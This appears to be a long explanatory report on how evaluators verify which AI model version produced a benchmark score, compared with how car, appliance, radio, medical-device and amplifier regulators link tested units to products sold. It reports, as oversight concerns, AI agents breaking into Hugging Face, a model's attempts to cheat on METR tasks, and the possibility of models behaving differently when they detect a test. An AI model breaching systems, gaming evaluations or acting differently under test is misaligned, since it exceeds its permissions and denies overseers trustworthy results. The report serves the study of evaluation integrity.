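OpenAI's publication terms could be a bigger obstacle. Transluce can't publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. If Transluce discovered that a launch score came from an unreleased checkpoint, that restriction might prevent it from telling readers. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management would at least learn of the discrepancy.

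Apollo has a similar difficulty because it can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo therefore could not report that the team ran a test on an earlier checkpoint based only on an engineer's remark. If OpenAI refused to confirm the remark, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions.

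Critics think OpenAI has kept too much control. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't already approved. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

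The criticism matters less for checking a version than for judging a company's safety culture. An inspector with the run log and the weights can check a version without reading Slack, but needs to choose which scores to examine. Transluce has to ask OpenAI for anything beyond its agreed access, and a developer that can refuse such a request can keep an inspector away from an awkward result.

Inspectors may also have little time. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated, with a total of six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to less reliable AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Tracing one score would take far less reading, but a launch page can contain dozens of scores.

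Embedded inspection is by far the most expensive of the four methods. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Few companies would pay for it just to verify benchmark labels, but adding that task to an existing inspection would probably cost little.

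### How evaluators describe the checkpoint they receive

Outside evaluators who test models before release have long had to work with versions that might change. METR's predecessor, ARC, tested early versions of GPT-4 in 2023. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes ARC as saying that a reliable judgment would require experiments on the final version. For GPT-4.5, METR got "an earlier checkpoint" a week before launch, according to a copy of its report on Longterm Wiki.

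The description was more precise for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) reported that OpenAI had given it access to both "the final checkpoint" and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. This answers the most important question about the tested version, and other evaluators could easily do the same. In one of its reports, SecureBio used the label "Pre-Release Checkpoint 2", which distinguishes that version from others it may have received, but customers can't use the label to request the model.

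METR still relied on OpenAI's statement about which version was final, because it accessed both versions through an API and could not hash the weights. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators often cannot verify the information they receive about models. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's report before publication. METR said the review did not change its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

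Giving evaluators more time can make it harder to ensure that they test the released version. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change significantly during that period. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A short test just before launch is more likely to use the final weights, but it gives evaluators less time to investigate. A developer could avoid this trade-off by giving evaluators an early checkpoint for the main work, then the final one to repeat the most important tests.

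### From the right weights to the product customers use

Each of these methods can establish which weights ran in a test, but not automatically which configuration customers receive. A hash, attestation or zero-knowledge proof that covered only the weights could not distinguish Claude Fable 5 from Claude Mythos 5, and neither could an inspector who compared only checkpoints.

Developers can extend these methods beyond the model itself. A commitment can include the system prompt and reasoning effort. A secure environment can contain the safety classifiers and the router as well as the model, and its signed statement would then cover all three. Adding these components would make the sealed software larger, with more places for faults, and the developer would have to issue a new statement whenever it adjusted a classifier. Developers adjust classifiers often, sometimes within hours of discovering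 an attack, so many would resist a rule that required a new audit each time.

A statement about weights also leaves out how the evaluator scored the test. METR estimated Sol's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, at about 11 hours when it counted attempts to cheat as failures. When it counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours. METR did not consider either figure a robust measurement. Even if OpenAI had proved which weights METR tested, a reader who saw only one of these figures would have had a very incomplete idea of what Sol could do.

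Signed answers also help only the customers who check them. A provider could send requests that ask for a signed statement to the audited model and the rest to a cheaper one. Software could check automatically, as Apple's does when it refuses to send data to a server that fails the check. For AI models, the customer's app or programming library would have to run the check, and the company being checked usually writes that software.

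## How do car regulators match the tested vehicle to the one on the road?

A car manufacturer may sell hundreds of thousands of cars based on tests of a few. Regulators in the United States and Europe therefore define in advance which cars a test covers and require manufacturers to report later changes. They can also read the software version from a customer's car. The Volkswagen emissions scandal showed that a test result can be misleading even when all these measures work as intended.

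### One test car for many sold

In the United States, a manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can sell a car. It first divides its cars into durability groups. Under *§ 86.1820-01 Durability group determination* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, cars in the same group should have emissions and emission-control parts that deteriorate in similar ways.

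The manufacturer then splits each durability group into test groups. eCFR's *§ 86.1827-01 Test group determination* requires the cars in a test group to have the same number and arrangement of cylinders, and normally to meet the same emission standards. Their engines can differ in size by up to 15% of the largest engine or 50 cubic inches (0.82 litres), whichever is more. A group whose largest engine is 2.0 litres could include one of about 1.2 litres. Manufacturers group electric cars by the battery's technology, capacity and voltage, and by the motor's type and size.

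The manufacturer picks the configuration in each test group that it expects to do worst on emissions, so the other cars should do at least as well. OpenAI did the opposite in its launch table for GPT-6 Astra, where it reported the best scores.

The grouping criteria don't include software, so two cars in one test group can run different engine software. A label under the bonnet gives the group's name, which links the car to a certificate but doesn't identify the software in its engine computer.

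European countries approve a "type" of vehicle, and an approval from one EU country is valid throughout the EU. Under *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), a laboratory chosen by the national authority tests vehicles representative of the type. A type can contain several variants, which differ in features such as body style or power source. Each variant can contain several versions, which differ in details such as engine capacity or maximum power.

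The manufacturer issues a certificate of conformity for every car it builds, with codes for the type, variant and version. If the codes match an approval, the manufacturer has declared that the car belongs to the approved version. The codes don't prove that the manufacturer built the car correctly, so the authority also checks samples from production, at least once every three years unless another rule sets a different frequency. An approval can lapse for one version and remain valid for the others.

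Regulators don't always assume that every car in a group performs equally well. For carbon dioxide, European laboratories can test one car that needs a lot of energy to drive the test cycle and one that needs little, then calculate a figure for each car in between:

*CO₂ = CO₂ of low car + K × (CO₂ of high car − CO₂ of low car)*

*K = (energy this car needs − energy low car needs) / (energy high car needs − energy low car needs)*

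Suppose the low car emits 110 grams per kilometre and the high car 130. A car whose energy needs are a quarter of the way between them gets a figure of 115. This works because emissions rise fairly steadily with the energy a car needs. AI scores are less predictable. In ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra did worse at low reasoning effort than with none, so testing only the lowest and highest settings would be a poor guide to scores at the settings in between.

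### When does a change need a new approval?

A European manufacturer must tell the authority without delay about any change to the details recorded in its approval file. The authority, not the manufacturer, then decides how to treat it:

| Decision | When it applies | What the authority does |
|---|---|---|
| Revision | The type still complies, and no test needs repeating | Issues updated pages that show what changed and when |
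| Extension | The change requires more tests, alters the certificate itself, or follows from new legal requirements | Issues an updated certificate with a new extension number and the reason |
| New approval | An extension can't cover the change | Refuses to amend the old approval and asks the manufacturer to apply again |

The authority keeps the file for ten years after the approval ends, with an index that records each change in order. An investigator can therefore work out which specification was valid when a particular car left the factory.

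US rules are more flexible about timing. A manufacturer can notify the EPA at the same time as it makes a change, but it has to recall and repair the cars at its own expense if the EPA finds they don't meet the standards.

Both systems are stricter than California's and New York's AI laws, which let large developers decide for themselves which changes require a new transparency report. A carmaker has to report even small changes that need no new test, while an AI developer can usually adjust a system prompt without telling anyone.

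### Reading the software version from a parked car

Since the 1990s, cars sold in the United States have had on-board diagnostics (OBD), a system that watches the emission controls for faults. California writes the most detailed rules for it, and the EPA bases its national requirements on them. The system also identifies the engine software:

1. The manufacturer gives each version of the software a calibration ID.
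2. The car's computer runs a calculation over the software and its data, and stores the result as a calibration verification number.
3. An inspector plugs a reader into the car's diagnostic port and sends a standard request for vehicle information, which the California Air Resources Board, or CARB, calls "Service $09".
4. The car returns the calibration ID and the verification number, and the inspector's system compares them with those the manufacturer has reported.

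The check takes a few minutes and doesn't require driving the car. California has used it in ordinary smog inspections since July 2021, and fails cars whose software neither the manufacturer nor the state has approved. The state's inspection rule for heavy vehicles, in the California Code of Regulations, *tit. 13 § 2196.3* (2022), includes a similar check and a comparison of the vehicle's diagnostic data with records from others of the same make or model year, which can reveal an odd result even if the numbers match.

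A match is good evidence that the owner hasn't installed ordinary tuning software, but not proof. The verification number usually has 32 bits, or about 4.3 billion possible values. If the calculation is simple, someone who alters the code can adjust a few unused bytes until the old number comes out. The hashes proposed for AI weights are much longer and designed to prevent this.

A more basic weakness is that the car's computer calculates the number itself. Altered software can return the number the inspector expects, just as an AI provider can return any model name with an answer. To rule this out, an investigator has to copy the code from the computer's memory and check it on another machine, which is laborious but possible because the investigator has the car.

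### How UN Regulation 156 handles updates

Manufacturers can now change a car's software over the internet after selling it, so a test on a new car may not describe the same car a year later. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 156* (2021), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, requires manufacturers to have a managed process for updates. It applies to vehicles whose software can be updated, and works roughly as follows:

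1. The manufacturer assigns an identification number, called an RXSWIN, to the software that affects a particular approval. The X stands for the number of the UN regulation concerned. For example, GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, a page on a site that follows vehicle rules, gives RX79SWIN for steering, which is the subject of Regulation 79.
2. It keeps a register of the software versions behind each number, with checksums or hashes.
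3. Before an update, it assesses whether the new software affects an approved system and whether existing test results still cover the vehicle.
4. If the update requires an extension or a new approval, the manufacturer must obtain it and change the identification number.
5. It confirms that the update suits the vehicles due to receive it, and tells their users what the update is for and which functions will change.
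6. An inspector can read the identification number, or the software versions if the car doesn't store that number, through the diagnostic port.

The number has to change only when an update leads to an extension or a new approval, so two cars with the same number can run slightly different code. A match means that, according to the manufacturer, both cars have software covered by the same approval. To find out exactly which code a car should contain, an authority needs the register, which the public has no right to see. According to GlobalAutoRegs, regulators have asked whether authorities other than the one that granted the approval can have access.

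The UK's Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA) audits the manufacturer's management system and interviews the people involved, according to VCA's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* (2026). It doesn't inspect every update. A certificate for the system lasts up to three years. The manufacturer first judges whether an update matters, so a wrong judgement could go unnoticed until someone audits the records or tests a car.

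A May 2026 proposal would add software identification provisions to 13 other UN regulations, including those on braking and steering (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). In February, OICA, the international association of carmakers, had doubted that repeating the provisions in each regulation would add much and warned of circular references (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R156*, 2026).

### The Volkswagen case

From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected emissions tests. According to the notice of violation the EPA sent the company in September 2015, the software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. In a laboratory test, the car runs on rollers and follows a published schedule of speeds, and the steering wheel hardly moves. When the readings fitted that pattern, the software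 ran the emission controls fully. On the road it reduced them, and the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess by putting portable measuring equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had commissioned the work. In *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues compared the results with the US limit of 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile:

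| Car | On-road emissions compared with the limit |
|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times as high |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times as high |
| BMW X5 | Generally at or below the limit, except on hilly rural roads |

Both Volkswagens met the limit in CARB's laboratory. The researchers had measured all three cars in the same way, so the BMW's results made it hard to blame the equipment or the roads. But they had tested only one car of each model, so a fault in the two Volkswagens was still possible, and they did not accuse the company of cheating.

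Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it began a recall to update the software. CARB tested the updated cars and still found high emissions on the road. It then designed a laboratory test that repeatedly ran one part of the official cycle, and emissions rose as the test went on. CARB and the EPA refused to certify the 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted installing a "defeat device", the legal term for software or hardware that weakens emission controls in normal use.

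The EPA's first notice covered about 482,000 cars in the United States, and Volkswagen said about 11 million worldwide had the software. In 2016 the company agreed to a US settlement of up to $14.7 billion, mostly to buy back or repair cars and compensate their owners. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. German prosecutors fined it €1 billion in 2018.

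Checking software versions would not have caught Volkswagen's emissions cheating. The cars tested in the laboratory and the cars sold to customers could run identical code, because that code switched between one behaviour for the test and another for the road. Their calibration IDs, verification numbers and even modern hashes would have matched.

Testing customers' cars was not enough either. Years before the first of these diesels went on sale, the EPA (1999) required manufacturers to test samples of cars in use. But those tests ran standard driving cycles in laboratories, which the software could recognise as easily in a customer's car as in a new one.

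Once the regulators knew what had happened, version records did help them identify the affected cars. The EPA's notice listed the cars by model year and test group, so the agency didn't have to examine each one.

### Road tests and checks on cars in use

Regulators responded mainly by making tests harder to predict. A week after its notice to Volkswagen, the EPA told all manufacturers that it might test cars in any conditions a car could reasonably meet in normal driving. The EU had been developing a road test since 2011 and made it compulsory for new types of car in September 2017. It first allowed cars to emit 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre on the road, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams. From 2020 it lowered the multiple for new types to 1.43, or about 114 milligrams. The allowance covers measurement error and the variety of real driving, but even the original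 road limit would have excluded cars with emissions like the Jetta's.

The EU also rewrote its approval law, which since September 2020 has required each member state to run at least one test for every 40,000 new motor vehicles registered there in the previous year, with a minimum of five. A country with two million registrations must run at least 50 tests, and ten of those must measure emissions. These are few tests for a market with many models, so authorities choose cars partly based on risk and complaints. They must also consider results from recognised independent testers.

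The European Commission can run its own tests on new cars it selects from a manufacturer's production or on registered cars whose owners agree. If it hires a laboratory, it can't use the one that did the original approval test. The Commission must publish the findings and name the manufacturer.

Some of the new powers address cars that recognise a test. If a test procedure allows a range of values for a condition, the authority must choose a value at random when it checks production cars. Approval and market surveillance authorities can demand access to a car's software and algorithms. The manufacturer must also give the Commission "all parameters and settings that are necessary to accurately replicate the test conditions", which is more than most AI developers publish about a benchmark run.

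Inspecting the code can reveal a defeat device that matching version numbers would miss. In *How They Did It*, Contag and colleagues (2017) built a tool to scan engine software for the kind of test detection that Volkswagen used. They examined about 900 software files and found a potential defeat device in more than 400. Many of those files were versions of closely related software, so the share is a poor guide to how common defeat devices are in cars generally. But the study shows that outsiders can find a defeat device once they have the code and know what to look for.

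### How far does the comparison with AI models go?

The rules on vehicle changes could transfer to AI fairly easily. A developer could keep a dated file for each model, report every change to the model, and let someone else decide whether old test results still apply. Regulation 156 already covers software that changes after sale, and its register of versions and hashes would work as well for a model and its safety classifiers as for a braking system.

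Evaluators can also imitate the road test by buying access through an ordinary account. They can then ask new questions that resemble everyday work, or reword those from a known benchmark, much as CARB rearranged the official driving cycle. A sharp fall in the score would suggest that the provider treats the benchmark specially or that the model was trained on its questions, but wouldn't show which.

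The comparison with cars is weakest when investigators need the product itself. The West Virginia researchers could obtain ordinary Volkswagens without the company's help, and CARB could test them repeatedly for months. A car keeps its software until someone updates it, so an investigator can still buy and measure a 2012 Jetta that missed the recall. Regulators could not have bought a copy of o3-preview, because a hosted AI model stays on the provider's machines. The provider can replace such a model overnight for every customer, and once it withdraws the old version, outsiders can no longer test it.

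An AI provider can also recognise a test more easily than a car's software can. The software has to infer from the steering wheel and the speed whether the car is in a laboratory, while the provider can check the account, the payment details and the text of each question.

Hosted models are easier to check than cars in one respect, because copies of a weights file are identical. Cars of the same version vary slightly in manufacture, so regulators have to test samples. An inspector who checked the weights on a provider's servers could in principle cover every customer those servers were supplying at that moment, but would also have to check the router and return after each update.

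Inspecting a model's weights is also harder than inspecting a car's software. Contag and colleagues could search for recognisable instructions that compared a car's movements with the test cycle. A model's weights contain no such instructions, but a model could learn during training to behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. An inspector with the right hash and full access to the weights might miss that behaviour without running the model on many kinds of prompt.

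## How do regulators of appliances, radios and medical devices identify and check models?

An inspector can read the software version from a customer's car, but most other products carry only a printed number. That number is useful for linking a product to a test result if the manufacturer must change it when the product changes, and if someone occasionally tests units taken from shops. Regulators of appliances, radios and medical devices have handled these two requirements differently. The FTC also sets the test conditions for advertised figures for home amplifiers.

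### How the United States rates a family of appliances

The US Department of Energy (DOE) sets minimum efficiency standards for refrigerators, air conditioners and many other appliances. Manufacturers rate each "basic model", which the eCFR defines as all units of one type from one manufacturer that use the same primary energy source and have "essentially identical" characteristics affecting energy or water use. A white refrigerator and a black one could therefore belong to the same basic model and have the same rating.

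eCFR's *Certification, Compliance, and Enforcement for Consumer Products and Commercial and Industrial Equipment* requires the manufacturer to send DOE a report before it starts selling a basic model, and again every year. The report lists each individual model number that the rating covers. The same number typically appears on the product's nameplate and in catalogues. With a narrow exception for custom-built commercial equipment, the model number and rating are public.

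eCFR's *General sampling requirements for selecting units to be tested* tells manufacturers to choose production units, or units representative of them, at random and normally to test at least two. They can't build one exceptional refrigerator and send it to the laboratory. They can't publish the best result either. The declared annual energy use of a refrigerator must be at least as high as the larger of these two figures:

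*average of the tested units*

*(average + t × s / √n) / 1.10*

*n* is the number of units tested, *s* is the standard deviation of their results, and *t* is a statistical factor that shrinks as *n* grows. For two units, *t* is 6.31.

Suppose two refrigerators of the same model use 400 and 410 kilowatt-hours a year. The average is 405, and the upper 95% confidence limit on the mean divided by 1.10 is 397, so the manufacturer can declare 405, the higher of the two. If the results are 390 and 420, the average is still 405, but the second figure rises to just over 454. The manufacturer must then declare at least 455 or test more units. A small, noisy sample therefore gives the manufacturer a worse rating.

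A manufacturer can swap in a similar component without new tests if energy use stays the same. If a change makes the product less efficient and alters its rating, the manufacturer has to certify a new basic model before selling it. A change that improves efficiency doesn't trigger this rule, so a rating can understate a product's efficiency but shouldn't overstate it.

When DOE finds that a basic model doesn't meet the standard, the manufacturer may fix it, but must give the corrected versions new model numbers and keep records showing that it modified every unit. The new numbers let buyers tell corrected versions from faulty ones.

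### Checking the settings used in an appliance test

Heat pumps raise a problem similar to that of the AI harness. Many vary their compressor speed to suit the weather, but manufacturers give laboratories instructions for overriding the controls and holding the compressor and fan at fixed settings that the heat pump might never use in a house.

Since July 7, 2026, DOE's rules have allowed it to run a heat pump under the pump's own controls and compare the results with those at the fixed settings. The measured capacity may be no more than 6% lower and the efficiency no more than 10% lower. If the gap is larger, the laboratory must correct the affected tests, for example by repeating them at the compressor speed it observed under normal control. A comparable check for AI would compare a score from a developer's research environment with one from the product as customers receive it.

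DOE's refrigerator test rules, which FindLaw reproduces, also cover features that would work unusually well in a laboratory. An energy-saving feature that switches on after the door has stayed closed for a long time must not operate during the test. The defrost heater must behave as it would in a typical room.

DOE can test any basic model at any time. If it suspects a breach, it can select units from the manufacturer, a distributor or a retailer, and for most consumer products it can test up to 21 of them. The manufacturer can't adjust these units beyond what the test procedure allows, or give them quality checks that other units don't get. The maximum penalty for a knowing violation is $575, but each unit sold can count separately, so the penalty for 10,000 refrigerators could reach $5.75 million.

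### Equivalent models and software updates in the EU

The EU keeps a database, EPREL, of products with energy labels. Before selling a new model, the supplier must enter the model's label information in the database, along with a model identifier, a code that distinguishes it from the supplier's other models. Newer labels carry a QR code that shoppers can scan to see the entry.

Suppliers often sell one design under several model identifiers. Under EU law, these models are equivalent if they share the same technical characteristics relevant to the energy label and the same product information sheet. One set of tests can cover all of them. The supplier must list them in a part of the product database that only authorities can see.

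Whether two appliance models are equivalent depends on what the label reports. By the same logic, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 could be equivalent on a mathematics test but not on a cybersecurity test.

If a supplier changes a product in a way that affects the label or the information sheet, the product becomes a new model and needs a new entry. National authorities re-test models, usually starting with one unit and testing three more if it fails. A failure also counts against equivalent models, so a supplier can't avoid the result by listing the same product under another name.

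Two EU rules deal with software:

- Suppliers may not sell products designed to change their performance automatically under test conditions in order to get a better result. This would cover a washing machine with software like Volkswagen's.
- Once a product is in use, the supplier needs the customer's explicit consent for an update that would worsen the figures behind its energy label. The customer must be able to refuse without an avoidable loss of function.

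An AI provider has no comparable duty to ask before it moves an alias to a new snapshot. The closest protection is a snapshot that customers can pin, if the provider offers one.

An honestly run test can still mislead if its conditions are unrealistic. The EU once rated vacuum cleaners by testing them with empty dust containers. Dyson objected that this didn't reflect ordinary use, and in 2018 the EU's General Court annulled the labelling rules for vacuum cleaners.

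### The gas-powered alarm clock

Energy Star is a voluntary US label for products that are more efficient than the legal minimum. Until 2010 its managers mostly accepted the manufacturers' own figures. *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes an undercover test by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress.

Investigators invented four manufacturing companies and gave them websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones. All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks. The investigators then submitted 20 products that did not exist. Energy Star approved 15, rejected two and had not answered on the other three when the investigation ended.

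In 2010, the US Government Accountability Office tested the Energy Star program by submitting fake products from fake companies. The program approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. It also approved a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator, probably because nobody read the description. Another approved product, a "room air cleaner", was shown on its maker's website as a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. Real businesses contacted two of the fake companies to place orders.

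Only four of the 20 products required independent verification, and these are the most informative cases:

| Product | What Energy Star did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilating fan | Checked with the designated testing organisation | Rejected |
| Compact fluorescent bulb | Insisted on certification by a designated laboratory | Rejected |
| Room air cleaner | Accepted an emailed assurance that it met a safety standard | Approved |
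| Decorative light string | Did not reply | Undecided |

Four products are too few to measure how well verification works, but they show why it failed for the air cleaner. The rule required a file number from a safety laboratory, and officials never asked the laboratory for confirmation. The written confirmation that Arena requires from AI developers has the same weakness if nobody checks it.

GAO tested only the controls that applied before approval. Officials told GAO that they also tested some products already on sale and that competitors reported each other, but acknowledged that their own tests covered only high-volume products.

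The EPA, which runs the programme with DOE, had already planned stronger checks. Since 2011, manufacturers have been able to use the label only after an EPA-recognised laboratory has tested the product and an independent certifier has reviewed the results. An invented product, such as the petrol-powered alarm clock, could therefore no longer pass. Each year, certifiers also test a share of the models they have certified, using units taken from the market where possible.

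### How a radio keeps its identifier through changes

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires certification of phones, Wi-Fi routers and other radio transmitters to prevent interference and excessive exposure to radio waves. Private certifiers approve the great majority of products on its behalf. According to eCFR's *Equipment Authorization Procedures*, they typically base a decision on tests of a single unmodified sample.

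The product must carry an FCC ID, which consists of a permanent code that the FCC assigns to the company, followed by a product code of up to 14 characters that the company chooses. By using the ID, the company warrants that every unit it sells under that ID conforms to the unit the laboratory measured, allowing for normal variation in mass production. Several trade names and model numbers can share one FCC ID if the devices are electrically identical.

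The FCC sorts changes by their effect on the radio signal. eCFR's *Changes in certificated equipment* sets out three classes that don't need a new certificate:

| Change | Example | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Class I: reported performance gets no worse | A new casing that doesn't affect the signal | Nothing |
| Class II: reported performance gets worse but stays within the limits | A new component that increases stray emissions | Submit test results and wait for acceptance before selling the changed device |
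| Class III: new software takes a software-defined radio outside its approved settings | An update that adds frequencies | Submit test results and wait for acceptance before loading the software |

In a software-defined radio, software controls properties such as frequency and power. The maker must block unapproved software, for example by requiring an electronic signature. Software changes that don't affect the radio signal need no filing, and other companies may make them.

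Most other changes to a device's basic frequency circuits or maximum power require a new certificate. Changes in any of the three classes in the table must keep the same FCC ID. A reader can therefore use the ID to look up an approval and its later amendments, but can't tell from the label alone which version is in the box. The ID is more like an AI model's alias than a snapshot, although the FCC limits what a company can change under the same ID.

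Certifiers also have to re-test some of the products they have approved. FCC's *TCB Surveillance* (2024), a set of staff slides, gives the minimum as 5% for radio performance and 1% for the radio energy that a user's body absorbs. The FCC recorded 33,925 authorisations in 2023, so the 5% rule implies about 1,700 re-tests. Under FCC (2022) guidance, only products that the certifier tests count towards the quota, so checking labels and manuals is not enough.

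The certifier can ask the manufacturer for a sample, which lets the manufacturer choose a good one. The certifier can also request a voucher and get the product from the marketplace. If the product fails, the certifier must immediately tell the manufacturer and the FCC.

On April 30, 2026, the FCC adopted an order to revise its post-market surveillance procedures, including the sampling rates (Federal Register, 2026). The laboratory that did the original test also does most re-tests, according to the FCC's *OET Seeks Comment on Revisions to Post-Market Surveillance Procedures* (2026), and the agency asked whether some should go elsewhere. It also asked whether testers should run some devices "out of the box" instead of relying only on a test mode supplied by the manufacturer.

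### When medical software becomes a new version

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires most medical devices to carry a unique device identifier, a code with two parts. The "device identifier" names the company and the version or model. The "production identifier" can give a serial number, batch or date. For software that customers download, the production identifier must include the version number, and the software must show the whole code when it starts or through a menu.

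A company must assign a new device identifier when a change results in a new version or model. The FDA defines a version or model as all devices whose specifications, performance, size and composition fall within limits that the company sets. A company that sets broad limits could therefore revise its software many times under one device identifier. A hospital could detect the revisions by checking the version number on the screen, but the FDA's public database lists only device identifiers.

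Whether the changed device needs fresh clearance is a separate decision. Clearance is the usual route to market for devices of moderate risk, and it requires the company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The company must apply again if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it greatly changes the device's intended use. FDA guidance from 2017 applies this to software:

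- **Usually no new clearance:** the company only strengthens cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device, or only restores the device to the specifications the FDA last cleared.
- **Usually new clearance:** the change creates a risk of significant harm that existing safeguards don't adequately control, or could significantly affect the clinical performance on which the intended use depends.

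A company that changes a medical device first decides for itself whether the change needs FDA review, and keeps a record of the decision that FDA inspectors can examine. It has to compare the changed device with the version the FDA last cleared, so it can't avoid review by dividing a large change into many small ones. The FDA's criteria for this decision are much more detailed than those California's and New York's AI laws give developers.

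Repeated applications would be a poor fit for AI software that a company expects to retrain. In December 2022 Congress authorised the FDA to approve certain changes in advance, and the agency issued final guidance for AI devices two years later. The company submits a predetermined change control plan with three parts:

1. It describes the specific modifications it intends to make.
2. It sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update, including the results the new version must achieve.
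3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the modifications, and explains how it will control the risks.

For example, the plan for a hypothetical program that detects collapsed lungs in X-rays might allow the company to retrain it on images from new scanners, provided the new version finds at least 95% of cases in a separate test set and raises no more false alarms than before. The company could send an update that met those conditions to hospitals without another application. It would need another application for an update that found only 93% of cases, or for one that began diagnosing pneumonia, because the plan didn't cover that use.

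The rules also limit gradual drift, because a company seeking clearance for a later device may compare it only with the version the FDA cleared before any changes under the plan. The plan connects each update to a test and a fixed starting point, which a list of version numbers can't do.

The FDA does little routine re-testing of software already on the market. It relies mainly on inspections, recalls and reports of injuries and malfunctions. It does test simpler products, such as medical gloves, which its laboratories fill with water to check for leaks. Hospitals can see when clinical software fails, but a small drop in accuracy could be hard to notice without a planned study.

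### The Amplifier Rule

The FTC's Amplifier Rule comes closest to regulating a capability claim. In the early 1970s, sellers of home audio equipment measured power in whatever way gave an impressive number. They could quote a brief peak instead of sustained output, or accept heavy distortion. Since 1974, the rule has required advertising that makes power claims to include a sustained power figure measured under set conditions.

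Sellers could still choose some of the conditions if they disclosed them. These included the electrical resistance of the loudspeaker, the range of sound frequencies and the amount of distortion. Two honest figures could therefore be impossible to compare. In 2024 the FTC fixed all three:

| Condition | Requirement since 2024 |
|---|---|
| Load | 8 ohms |
| Frequency range | 20 to 20,000 hertz, roughly the limits of human hearing |
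| Total harmonic distortion | Less than 1% |

The amplifier must first run for an hour at one-eighth of its rated power. It must then sustain full power for at least five minutes at any frequency in the range, in a room at 25°C or warmer. The advertised power is a minimum, so a buyer can expect at least that much from every unit.

Suppose an amplifier delivers 100 watts per channel under these conditions, but 180 watts into a 4-ohm speaker at a single frequency with 10% distortion. Both figures are true, but the seller must give the 100-watt figure and can't make the 180-watt figure more prominent. The choice between ARC Prize's standard and adapter scores for Astra is similar.

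Sellers had disclosed their test conditions for decades, but in 2024 the FTC still decided that buyers needed a common test to compare products. Similarly, a footnote naming an AI model's reasoning effort and harness would help an expert interpret one score, but it wouldn't make that score comparable with a rival model's.

The comparison with AI is limited because watts remain a sensible measure of an amplifier for decades, while developers can master an AI benchmark within months. A regulator that fixed one benchmark in law would soon have an obsolete test. The amplifier rule also covers test conditions more than the product's identity. It has no register of tested versions, and the FTC doesn't routinely buy amplifiers to check them. The FTC can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation, but only after it learns of the problem through its own work or from a competitor or a reviewer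 with measuring equipment.

### What re-testing has found

| Regime | Identifier | Change that breaks the link to the test | Who tests units from the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| US appliances | Model number, grouped into a basic model | One that worsens the energy rating | DOE |
| EU energy labels | Model identifier in EPREL | One that affects the label or information sheet | National authorities |
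| Energy Star | Model number on the certified list | One that affects whether the product qualifies | Independent certifiers |
| Radios | FCC ID | One that affects the signal beyond the permitted classes | Certifiers and the FCC |
| Medical devices | Device identifier and production identifier | One that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless a plan covers it | The FDA, for a few products |
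| Amplifiers | None under the rule | Any that makes the advertised power untrue | Nobody routinely |

Tests of products on sale find mismatches, though the evidence is uneven. In January 2010 the appliance maker Haier settled a DOE investigation into four freezer models. Haier had concluded that a faulty part might have made them use more energy than it had reported, and it agreed to repair them for free in customers' homes. GAO credits competitors with exposing the problem. Competitors' complaints also led DOE to examine LG's refrigerators and order LG to remove the Energy Star label from some of them. LG disputed the test method in court, including how laboratories should treat the ice maker, so that case was partly about how the refrigerators were configured for testing.

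The European Court of Auditors reported in 2020 that between 10% and 25% of products covered by the EU's efficiency and labelling rules might not comply. This estimate includes missing or incorrect labels as well as false efficiency figures. The range is wide because authorities test too few products to measure the rate well.

Buying a product independently lets a regulator check what the manufacturer says about its sample. Some manufacturers that sent the FCC samples without the required label said that the fault affected only those units. When the agency bought the same products, those units had no label either (FCC 2023, April slides), so the samples had been representative.

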